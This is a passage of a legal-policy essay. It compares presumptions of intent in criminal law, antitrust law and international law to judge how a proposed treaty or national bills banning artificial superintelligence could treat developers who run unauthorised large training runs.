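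In Salabiaku v. France, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the presumption of innocence. It held that states must keep presumptions "within reasonable limits" that account for what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had considered whether events beyond Salabiaku's control had made the offence unavoidable, so he had a real chance to defend himself. But his conviction stood only on the customs charge, which required no proof of what he knew. The case therefore gives less support for presuming a serious criminal purpose than its result might suggest.

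The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights where possible, which lets them change a statute's effect without striking it down. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man carrying two kilograms of cocaine said he thought the bag held scrap jewellery. The statute gave him a defence if he "proves" that he neither knew nor suspected that he had drugs. A majority of the House of Lords, then the highest British court, thought this should impose only a burden of production. Otherwise a jury would have to convict someone whose story was as likely to be true as false. The Act came into force too late to help Lambert.

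*Sheldrake v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004) decided two appeals together, with different results. Sheldrake was drunk and in charge of a car, and the Lords required him to prove that he had been unlikely to drive it. He knew his own plans best, and the offence carried at most three months in prison. The other defendant faced up to ten years for belonging to a banned organisation. He had a defence if he proved that he joined before the ban and had taken no part since. By three votes to two, the Lords reduced this burden of proof to a burden of production. Lord Bingham observed that terrorist organisations do not keep minutes that a member could use to prove he was inactive.

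### Treaties that permit an inference

Drafters of criminal treaties have for decades dealt with the difficulty of proving intent. Article 3(3) of the 1988 UN drug trafficking convention provides that knowledge, intent or purpose "may be inferred from objective factual circumstances". The UN conventions on organised crime (2000, Article 5(2)) and corruption (2003, Article 28) use nearly the same words. These provisions were presumably meant for courts that might otherwise insist on a confession or something close to it. The word "may" means that courts are permitted, but not required, to draw the inference.

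Almost every country has joined all three conventions, including the United States and China. The same negotiators were much more hesitant about shifting the burden of proof. In the drug convention, they invited states to consider reversing the burden of proof on the lawful origin of suspected drug proceeds, but only as far as domestic law allows, and only to confiscate property rather than convict its owner. In the corruption convention, they asked states to consider making it a crime for officials to have wealth they cannot reasonably explain, subject to each state's constitution. Canada declared that it would not create this offence because it would conflict with the presumption of innocence, while China has had such an offence for decades.

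The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court is the strictest of these treaties. Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision provides otherwise. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A pre-trial chamber in the *Bemba* case (2009) read this to exclude recklessness. The chatbot firm's executives, who know only that their model may be dangerous, would not meet Article 30's standard.

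Article 67(1)(i) protects defendants from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". The phrase "onus of rebuttal" appears to rule out even a duty to produce some evidence. The court's *Elements of Crimes* still allows judges to infer intent from relevant facts and circumstances. If states ever made seeking superintelligence a crime against humanity, as MIRI suggests in a footnote, the court's prosecutors could cite a secret training run as evidence of intent but could not use the clause to presume it.

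### The clause in a criminal statute

The table shows how each system would probably treat three versions of the clause if the aim to create superintelligence were an element of a serious crime.

| Where | The accused must disprove the aim | The accused must produce some evidence of another aim | The court may infer the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unconstitutional | Undecided | Allowed if the inference is reasonable on the facts |
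| Canada | Infringes the presumption of innocence; the state would have to justify it | Same, but easier to justify | Allowed |
| United Kingdom | Courts would probably reduce it to a burden of production | Usually allowed | Allowed |
| European Court of Human Rights | Depends on what is at stake and on the defence available | Usually allowed | Allowed |
| International Criminal Court | Forbidden | Apparently forbidden | Allowed |

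An irrebuttable version, which is one possible reading of MIRI's clause, would do worse than the first column almost everywhere.

The breadth of the basic fact is just as serious a problem. In *Oakes*, the court based its reasoning on the smallest quantity of drugs that the statute covered. The clause covers a team that accidentally exceeds the limit and, on its wide reading, a university lab that trains a small model without approval. Nobody could say with much confidence that these developers are probably trying to build superintelligence. Drafters could narrow the clause by requiring proof that the accused knew the run was over the limit and hid it. That would exclude most innocent cases, but it would still cover a firm that hid a commercial model from both its competitors and the regulator.

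A treaty could avoid nearly all of these problems by borrowing from the UN conventions: "The aim of creating artificial superintelligence may be inferred from objective factual circumstances, including the size of a training run and any steps taken to conceal it." Prosecutors would then have to present all the evidence about the firm's training run, including its secrecy, its research plans and what its staff told each other, and they would sometimes lose.

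Countries would also apply a mandatory clause unevenly. An American court would strike it down, but a Chinese court might enforce it. Chinese law already requires officials to account for unexplained wealth, and China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty protecting the presumption of innocence. The two countries MIRI's draft depends on would then require different proof to convict people for the same conduct, and each could accuse the other of cheating.

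### The American and British bills

Lawmakers in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Neither bill presumes that someone who exceeds a compute limit wants to create superintelligence.

The American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose full text is public. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the act would ban systems that outperform humans in most domains or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department sets rules. The chatbot firm's run is below that threshold.

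The run might still be illegal, because the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These characteristics include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence.

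The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, Reason reports. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, also mentions anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. In American law, an attempt normally requires purpose. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, which applies "in some cases", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

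Recklessness fits the sponsors' reasons for the bill. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders complains that companies are losing control of their technology, and a company can lose control without wanting to. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the executives consciously took an unjustified risk, which is much closer to what the chatbot firm did than an aim to build superintelligence.

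The difficulty is that the list of traits includes the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier labs already run. If so, a lab that knows what its own models can do would have trouble denying the mental element. Congress would have decided in advance that such models are steps toward superintelligence, and a defendant could not dispute that in court. Supporters may answer that the bill is meant to stop those labs. Cappelletti notes that the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

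The British bill comes closer to a presumption. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, and his version may differ in detail from ControlAI's full public draft. Section 7 of that draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, creates two offences: intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, and engaging in activities "with reckless disregard" to the risk of doing so. Either carries up to life imprisonment. Intending some benefit from the work is not a defence.

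Section 8 defines "reckless" more broadly than English courts generally do. Since *R v G* (2003), the courts have generally required that a reckless person was aware of the risk. Under section 8, it is enough that someone "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk that a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have considered. Under the Model Penal Code, that can be mere negligence rather than recklessness.

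Section 8 makes this easier to prove. The court presumes a substantial risk if the developer's activities led to a material improvement in a "precursor skill", such as hacking or manipulating people. Breaking the government's prescribed precautions also establishes reckless disregard, "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", if the breach is materially connected with the risk. Suppose the chatbot firm skips a required step for filtering hacking material out of its training data, and the new model is noticeably better at hacking. The breach alone carries a fine, but with the two presumptions it could support a charge with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

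The presumption of recklessness is fairly mild in form. Contrary evidence can rebut it, and the court must also consider any extra precautions and how foreseeable the risk was. This resembles the burden of production that the House of Lords preferred in *Lambert*. The presumption of risk has no such qualification, so it is unclear whether a defendant could rebut it with evidence.

Section 22 is harsher. Anyone who "participates in" activities that contribute to another person's offence counts as having committed it too. Prosecutors need not prove that the participant had a guilty mind. Participants have a defence only if they show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The engineer who maintained the cooling system would have to establish all three. British judges would probably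 reduce this to a burden of production, given the possible life sentence. Parliament could write that into the law by copying section 118 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which requires the prosecution to disprove certain defences beyond reasonable doubt once the defendant brings enough evidence to raise them. Those defences include that someone who possessed a suspicious article had no terrorist purpose.

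More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is considering narrower measures on national security risks. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that bills from individual members rarely become law.

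### Is it fair to make the developer explain?

There is a reasonable case for making developers explain themselves, partly because they control the evidence. The inactive member of a banned organisation had no minutes to support his defence, but a chatbot firm has plenty of records. The firm also knows its own plans, and Sheldrake's knowledge of his own plans counted against him.

The firm also chose to enter a regulated field. In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a Canadian case about misleading holiday advertisements, Justice Cory argued that people who enter a regulated business accept its conditions, including a duty to show that they took proper care. A firm that spends $12 million on a three-month training run does so deliberately. If it did this under a worldwide ban, it could have applied for permission, and it seems reasonable to ask why it didn't.

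Choosing a regulated field is a good reason to make a firm prove that it had a permit, and English courts already treat licences this way. In *R v Edwards* (1975), a man accused of selling alcohol without a licence had to prove that he had one. The choice is a weaker reason to make the firm prove its purpose, which is much harder to document than a permit. It is also a weaker reason to put that burden on an engineer who joined later, because the choice was the firm's and the engineer may have known nothing about the permit.

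Difficulty getting evidence is a weaker reason to presume intent inside a country than between countries, because a government can search its own companies. American corporations also have no privilege against self-incrimination. Under ControlAI's draft, inspectors could demand documents and explanations and test the model.

Under the British draft, concealing or destroying required records carries at most two years in prison, while developing superintelligence carries up to life, so a guilty executive has an incentive to destroy the records. One remedy is to let the court treat the destruction as evidence of what the records contained. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar inference in *John Murray v. United Kingdom* (1996). Police had found Murray in a house where the IRA was holding an informer captive, and he refused to explain why he was there. The court allowed the trial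 judge to count his silence against him because the other evidence clearly called for an explanation. A hidden computing cluster with wiped logs also calls for an explanation.

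## Antitrust rules that treat conduct as proof

Antitrust law, which bars companies from suppressing competition, uses presumptions more freely than criminal law. Its defendants are mostly companies, and they usually risk losing money or a merger rather than going to prison. Over more than a century, courts and regulators have tried presumptions of varying strength and dropped or softened several after seeing how they worked.

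### Practices that are illegal in themselves

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, bans every contract "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They usually judge a restraint by studying its effects in its market, an approach lawyers call the rule of reason. But a few practices are illegal per se (in themselves), and a court that finds one does not ask whether it did any harm.

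Price fixing is the standard example. In the 1930s, small refiners in the American Midwest had more gasoline than they could store and sold the surplus cheaply. The major oil companies agreed to buy it, which raised prices. They told the court that they were only ending ruinous competition and that federal officials had known about the scheme. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated their convictions and refused to consider whether the prices were reasonable or what evils the companies said they were curing.

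The Court gave its reasons in *Northern Pacific Railway Company v. United States* (1958). The railway had sold and leased land on condition that the occupants ship their goods on its trains, unless a competitor was cheaper. Justice Black wrote that some practices do so much harm and so little good that they are "conclusively presumed to be unreasonable". Such a rule lets businesses know what is prohibited and spares courts a long economic investigation.

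The per se rule is an irrebuttable presumption about effects rather than intent. The Supreme Court refused to presume intent in the same way in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a criminal case about manufacturers who told each other their prices. The trial judge had instructed jurors that if the exchanges affected prices, the law presumed that the manufacturers had intended this. The Court held that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence, which the jury must decide on the evidence. In ordinary price-fixing cases, lower courts have since treated knowingly joining the agreement as sufficient intent. Per se rules are therefore a poor precedent for MIRI's clause. They would support a flat ban on training above the limit, which the draft already contains.

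### Why courts wanted experience first

In 1963 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether manufacturers could confine their dealers to fixed territories, because it knew too little about the practice. But four years later, in a case about Schwinn bicycles, it made many such restrictions illegal per se. *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977) concerned a struggling television maker that had limited where its retailers could sell and had then gained market share against bigger rivals. The Court concluded that such limits often help competition between brands, and overruled the Schwinn decision.

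In *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007), the US Supreme Court overturned a much older rule, a 1911 precedent that made agreements on minimum resale prices illegal per se. Leegin, which made belts and handbags, had stopped supplying a Texas shop that discounted its goods by 20%. Because of the precedent, the trial court excluded Leegin's expert evidence on the benefits of its pricing policy, and the shop's owner won nearly $4 million at trial.

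The Supreme Court overruled the precedent by five votes to four. It said that a per se rule is appropriate only when courts have had "considerable experience" with a practice and can confidently predict that they would condemn it in almost every case. Minimum prices do not meet that test. They can protect a cartel, but they can also protect a shop that spends money on trained staff and would otherwise lose customers to a discounter who doesn't. The Court also noted that respected economists doubted the old rule and that both federal antitrust agencies wanted to end it.

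The American Antitrust Institute (2007), a group that favours strong enforcement, criticised the decision, telling the Senate that the Court had flouted Congress's support for the old rule and underplayed the risk of higher prices and less innovative retailing. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), argued in effect that the old rule had never had much economic support. It traced the rule to a nineteenth-century property doctrine against restricting what buyers do with their goods. If the comment is right, American courts conclusively presumed harm for 96 years without anyone having properly established it.

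### Reading a purpose from a price

European law has a presumption much closer to MIRI's, because it infers a company's intent from a number. AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, dominated the European market for organic peroxides. When ECS, a small English producer, began selling to AKZO's customers in the plastics industry, AKZO threatened it and then offered very low prices to the flour mills that were ECS's main customers. EU law forbids a dominant company from driving out rivals by selling at a loss, but courts need a way to tell this from ordinary price cutting.

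In *AKZO v Commission* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant company has no interest in pricing below average variable cost except to eliminate competitors. Average variable cost covers only expenses that rise with output, such as raw materials. A price above that level but below average total cost, which also includes each unit's share of fixed expenses such as rent, is abusive only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

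Suppose a dominant firm makes 100,000 kilograms of a chemical a month. Its variable costs are €6 a kilogram and its fixed costs are €400,000 a month. Its average total cost is therefore €10 a kilogram.

| Price per kg | Monthly result if it sells | Monthly result if it stops production | What the accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €500,000 loss | €400,000 loss | The price and the costs |
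| €8 | €200,000 loss | €400,000 loss | The price, the costs and a plan to eliminate a rival |
| €11 | €100,000 profit | €400,000 loss | AKZO's cost test does not condemn the price |

At €5, the firm would lose less by shutting the factory. The presumption applies because the ordinary profit motive can't explain that price, so the firm must expect some other reward, most obviously higher prices once its rival has gone. At €8, the presumption doesn't apply, because the firm has an innocent reason to keep selling in a slump. Each kilogram contributes €2 to rent that it must pay anyway.

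In *France Télécom v Commission* (2009), the court called prices below variable cost "prima facie abusive" and said that a dominant company charging them is presumed to have no economic aim except eliminating its competitors. "Prima facie" leaves some room for another explanation, since a firm might sell at such prices to clear stock that is about to expire.

For prices between average variable cost and average total cost, the court inferred AKZO's plan to eliminate its competitor ECS partly from the fact that AKZO charged some of its own customers more than average total cost while offering comparable customers of ECS prices below that level. A general policy of low prices would not explain the difference.

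A FLOP count does not rule out innocent motives in this way. The chatbot firm can hope to earn back its $12 million by selling the model. A worldwide ban would prevent open sales, but the firm could still pass the model off as a smaller one or use it in-house. A secret run so expensive that no concealed business could recover its cost would be a closer equivalent to the price of €5. A treaty could presume an aim from such a run and require evidence of a plan for smaller runs.

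### Mergers and a burden that returns to the accuser

American merger law also starts with a number, market share, but companies can rebut the presumption it creates. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge, which would have given them at least 30% of the market. The Supreme Court held that a merger producing such a large share and significantly increasing concentration is unlawful unless evidence clearly shows that it will not harm competition.

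The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the steps in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990). The government first shows that the merger would leave a highly concentrated market, which raises the presumption. The companies must then produce evidence that the market shares are misleading. If they do, the government must prove the harm with further evidence, and it bears the burden of persuasion throughout. The stronger the government's statistical case, the more evidence the companies need to answer it. The merger involved drilling rigs for underground mines, and the government lost. So few rigs were sold each year that one or two contracts could transform the market shares, and the buyers were sophisticated companies able to protect their own interests.

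The federal agencies' current thresholds come from their 2023 guidelines, which measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Six equal firms give an index of about 1,667, and a merger of two of them raises it to about 2,222. Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Issue Final Merger Guidelines* explains that the agencies presume harm if a merger raises the index by at least 100 to a level above 1,800. They also presume harm if the merged firm's share passes 30% and the index rises by at least 100. JD Supra gives the example of firms with shares of 28% and 2.1%, whose merger would just pass both thresholds.

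The agencies have changed these numbers over time, adopting 1,800 in 1982, raising it to 2,500 in 2010 and returning to 1,800 in 2023. Andrew Ferguson, the Trump administration's chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, kept the 2023 guidelines in force in a memo to staff, *Merger Guidelines* (2025). His main reason was stability, according to The Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights*. The guidelines do not bind courts, but courts have often cited them for the presumption, as Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reports.

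The presumption still divides antitrust lawyers. The Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), a notice for a debate, summarises the two sides. Defenders say the presumption makes the law predictable and lets regulators stop harmful mergers efficiently. Critics say it rests on outdated economics and shifts a heavy burden to companies on little evidence. According to the notice, some states have used the presumption against a merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery on estimated shares of roughly 27% or more, so even a well-known threshold can be applied loosely.

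For AI, the *Baker Hughes* sequence would require the chatbot firm to explain an undeclared run by producing its sales plans and internal messages. The accuser would then have to prove the firm's aim. The sliding scale would also help, because a team that exceeded the limit by accident would have little to explain, while one that hid a run a hundred times above the limit would need a very good explanation.

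### A presumption that companies almost never rebut

A legally rebuttable presumption may be impossible to rebut in practice. When a subsidiary joins a cartel, the European Commission often also fines its parent company. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), which concerned a cartel in an animal-feed vitamin, the Court of Justice confirmed that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary is presumed to exercise decisive influence over its conduct. The Commission need not show that the parent knew about the cartel. The parent can avoid liability only by proving that the subsidiary decided its own conduct on the market.

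Hardly any parent companies have rebutted this presumption. In 2011 Elf Aquitaine, Air Liquide and Edison all had fines annulled, but only because the Commission had not properly explained why it rejected their evidence. That year, a foundation that owned a Belgian removals company persuaded the General Court, the EU's lower court, that it had rebutted the presumption, but the Court of Justice reversed that decision two years later. The Court of Justice had already said in *Elf Aquitaine* that a presumption can be rebuttable even if the evidence against it is hard to produce.

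That is true in principle, but the parent has to prove that it did not use a power it clearly had, and ordinary head-office supervision counts against it. The presumption is tolerable mainly because companies usually control the subsidiaries they wholly own. It also stops a group from leaving its liability with a subsidiary that has no money. A developer asked to prove that it never sought superintelligence would also have to prove a negative, but without the same assurance that the presumption is usually correct.

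### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large technology companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway and hold a lasting position. The law presumes all this from numbers. The main ones are a market value of €75 billion or annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion, along with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, sustained for three years. (The EU's AI Act uses a similar technique with training compute.)

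A company can offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that "manifestly call into question" the presumption based on its numbers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to bigger platforms. The General Court of the European Union (2024) rejected both arguments. It considered the company's value a sign of financial strength and found that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram, according to a passage quoted in Engadget's *TikTok will still be a 'gatekeeper' under the Digital Markets Act*.

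ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice heard the case in May 2026. In October an advocate general, who gives the court independent advice, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that ByteDance wanted mere doubts to be enough to force an investigation. The advocate general instead required a "high degree of plausibility" and arguments with no easily identifiable weaknesses. If a company meets that standard, the Commission must investigate before rejecting its arguments. The company must submit all its evidence with its initial notification. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

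Schrepel objects that this reverses ordinary EU competition law, in which the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can present new evidence even in court. The objection is serious, but gatekeeper status imposes duties for the future without finding that the company did anything wrong, and the company faces penalties only if it breaks those duties.

Other companies have rebutted this presumption, unlike parent companies in cartel cases. Apple's iMessage met the thresholds but avoided designation after a market investigation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026). Microsoft's search engine Bing, its advertising service and its browser Edge did too, according to Stanciuc's *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026). Opera, a rival browser maker, challenged the Edge decision, arguing that Windows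 users have to go through Edge to download another browser.

The General Court dismissed Opera's case in September 2026. *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that few people used Edge compared with other browsers and that its reliance on the Blink browser engine limited Microsoft's control over it. The court found that Edge's installation on every Windows computer did not make up for this. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage* adds that the judges refused to give the raw number of users more weight than other evidence.

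Microsoft succeeded because it had direct evidence about the presumed fact, its importance as a gateway. The user threshold is a proxy for that importance, and comparative usage measures it better. If a treaty presumed that an AI model was dangerous, the developer could likewise provide direct evidence by letting inspectors test the model. MIRI's clause presumes intent, and showing that the model is weak would do little to rebut that, because a developer can aim at superintelligence and fail.

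### The cost of each kind of mistake

How strong a presumption should be depends partly on which mistakes do more damage. The best-known argument about this is in Frank Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). Easterbrook argued that judges often cannot tell whether an unfamiliar business practice is harmful, so they will err in both directions. If they wrongly permit a harmful practice, the resulting high prices attract new competitors, who eventually erode the monopoly. If they wrongly condemn a useful one, the precedent binds every other firm and no market force removes it. He concluded that courts should lean towards permitting practices when in doubt. He accepted a flat ban on cartels because so few are beneficial that looking for them is not worthwhile.

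The economist and lawyer Jonathan Baker criticised this reasoning in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015). He argued that new competitors often fail to arrive, that some cartels and monopolies last for many years, and that a wrong acquittal sets a precedent other firms can exploit. The history of resale prices gives Easterbrook some support, since a doubtful rule survived for 96 years, but it doesn't show that monopolies disappear any faster. The disagreement is largely about facts, and Easterbrook's framework can support tough rules under different factual assumptions.

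The facts are very different for superintelligence, because on MIRI's premises nobody would survive to correct a wrong acquittal. Easterbrook's method would then favour condemning too much over too little.

Antitrust courts adopt a conclusive rule when they have seen over many years that a practice is almost always harmful. No such record exists for unauthorised AI training, because no treaty yet requires authorisation. Courts could study resale prices for a century because each mistake cost some shoppers some money. The best reply to the demand for similar experience with AI is that waiting for several catastrophes before adopting a rule is useless if the first one kills everyone.

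The reply is right about catastrophes, but a presumption of aim needs a different kind of record, one that shows what people who break the limit are usually trying to do. Inspectors could learn this from every violation they investigate, including the harmless ones. A treaty could start with a weak presumption and let its parties strengthen it if most hidden runs turned out to be superintelligence projects. Someone who thinks the first serious attempt may succeed will still find this too slow and will want to stop every unauthorised run immediately.

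Merger law can restrict conduct without presuming that it is harmful. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, before they complete it. Completing it early is a violation even if the merger is harmless. A treaty could similarly require a developer to stop an unauthorised run at once, but leave judgment of the run's purpose until inspectors have read the developer's files. If the developer or its government refused to stop the run, the refusal would be better evidence of a dangerous aim than the run's size.

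## Liability without intent

Merger law penalises companies for closing a deal during the waiting period, regardless of intent. A treaty could likewise penalise the chatbot firm's unauthorised run without considering the firm's aim.

Courts have dealt with rules like this since the nineteenth century, and they accept them much more readily when the penalty is small.

### Light penalties and heavy ones

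In 1846 an English court held a dealer liable for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he had no reason to suspect that it was adulterated. Baron Parke, one of the judges, conceded that an innocent man might suffer under the rule. But if officers had to prove that a dealer knew, he said, they "would be very seldom able to do so".

Justice Jackson retold this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952). As factories, traffic and mass-produced food exposed people to new dangers, lawmakers imposed duties on whoever was in charge, with criminal penalties for breaching those duties. Adulterated milk does the same harm whatever the seller intended, and the seller can usually prevent that harm with reasonable care. The penalties were generally small, and a conviction did not gravely damage the offender's reputation.

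Jackson refused to extend this reasoning to theft. Morissette, who collected scrap iron in winter, was deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan when he took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings, which he sold for $84. He took them in broad daylight and told investigators he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider this belief, ruling that criminal intent was "presumed by his own act".

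The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Morissette had intended to take the casings, but that did not establish an intent to steal them. Similarly, a deliberate training run does not establish an aim to create superintelligence.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a newer crime with a heavy penalty. In Staples's home, federal agents found a rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically. That made it a machine gun, and possessing one without registering it carried up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge told jurors that they could convict him if he knew he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to be regulated.

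The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew his rifle could fire automatically. It doubted that Congress would impose such a severe penalty on people who did not know the relevant facts. It also distinguished rifles from hand grenades, whose owners should expect strict rules. About half of American homes contained a gun, and most gun owners had no reason to think they were doing anything suspect. Congress could still remove the knowledge requirement by saying so clearly.

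Under a worldwide ban, a secret run of 3×10^24 FLOP would resemble the grenade case, because anyone spending $12 million on it would know the activity was regulated. A university lab's run that passes 10^22 FLOP after a week is closer to the rifle case. Even for the large run, *Staples* supports requiring proof that the developer knew it was over the limit. That knowledge is much easier to prove than the developer's aim, since developers keep track of their chips and running time.

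### The supermarket president

Someone inside a company has to answer for its violations, but the chief executive often knows little about daily operations. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents in Acme's Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and again in March 1972. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". A jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

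In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the rodent problem in Baltimore and that he failed to do so, but not that he knew about it. An executive who claims to have been "powerless" to prevent a violation must bring some evidence of this, but the government still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The three dissenters agreed that the law could punish this kind of negligence but objected that the trial judge had left jurors to decide for themselves what "responsible" meant.

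Applied to AI, this approach would cover the chatbot firm's chief executive, who could have stopped the run, but not the engineer who maintained the cooling system. It fits how companies are organised better than ControlAI's British draft, under which the engineer would have to establish a defence.

Decisions like *Park* still leave a lot to prosecutors' discretion. In an earlier food and drug case, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court trusted "the good sense of prosecutors" to prevent injustice. *Punishment Without Culpability* argues that this trust was misplaced, because between 1952 and 1962 the Court considered four prosecutions of people it thought morally innocent, including Morissette. A prosecutor under pressure to act against AI companies might be no more restrained.

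### Proving reasonable care

Canadian courts reached a compromise in a pollution case. The city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company to dispose of its waste. The company buried several freshwater springs and piled the waste on top, until the mound came within twenty feet of a creek and polluted it. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors then charged the city. Lower courts disagreed about whether prosecutors had to prove the city was at fault.

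In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada divided offences into three categories. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind. For most regulatory offences, it need only prove the prohibited act, but the accused can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that they took all reasonable care (the defence of due diligence). Absolute liability, which allows no such defence, applies only where the legislature has made that clear.

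Justice Dickson considered the usual arguments for absolute liability, that people take more care when they know no excuse will help them and that proving fault in thousands of petty cases would overwhelm the courts. He found no evidence for the first. Someone who already takes every reasonable precaution has little reason to take more if they will be punished anyway. Courts also hear evidence of care at sentencing, so they might as well hear it when they decide on guilt. And even with a minor conviction, the accused loses time, pays legal fees and suffers some public disgrace.

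He put the burden of persuasion on the accused because companies usually hold the evidence of their own precautions. The same court later upheld this reversed burden for regulatory offences in *Wholesale Travel*. *Les défis du droit pénal de l'environnement* (Robert, 1993) examines that decision critically.

The main advantage of this defence for AI is that reasonable care leaves records. A firm may be unable to prove that it never intended to build superintelligence, but it can show who checked the FLOP count, how often, and what was supposed to happen as the count neared the limit. For companies, Dickson asked whether senior management had set up a proper system to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make it work.

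Suppose the team that planned to use 9×10^23 FLOP but used 1.1×10^24 had installed and tested an automatic cut-off, which then failed because of a software fault the team could not reasonably have foreseen. The team would escape conviction. A team that only estimated the total at the start would probably be convicted, and a firm that hid its run would have no defence. In each case, inspectors could still stop the run and secure the model, because the defence protects the developer from punishment but does not make the run lawful.

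### States without fault

Governments have less protection than companies from liability without intent. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published its articles on state responsibility as *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The article does not mention fault. According to the commentary, intention is irrelevant unless the obligation itself requires it, as obligations in some weapons treaties do.

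Negotiators therefore have to decide how strict to make a government's obligation. The reporting duty in MIRI's draft covers even runs that the government doesn't know about, which is close to absolute liability. Negotiators could instead require governments to take all reasonable steps to find and stop unauthorised runs, which would be the Canadian approach applied to states. MIRI's version removes an excuse for lax monitoring, but a diligent government would be in breach if it missed one well-hidden cluster.

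Some treaties go further and make states pay for harm from lawful activities. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The rule covers any launch from its territory, including a private company's. For damage in space, the claimant must prove fault. The difference makes sense because people on the ground, unlike countries with satellites, have not chosen to take part in a risky activity.

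Canada made a claim under the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across the country's north. The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, covering only the costs it thought it could clearly attribute to the satellite. In a 1981 settlement that did not mention liability, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth of the full cost.

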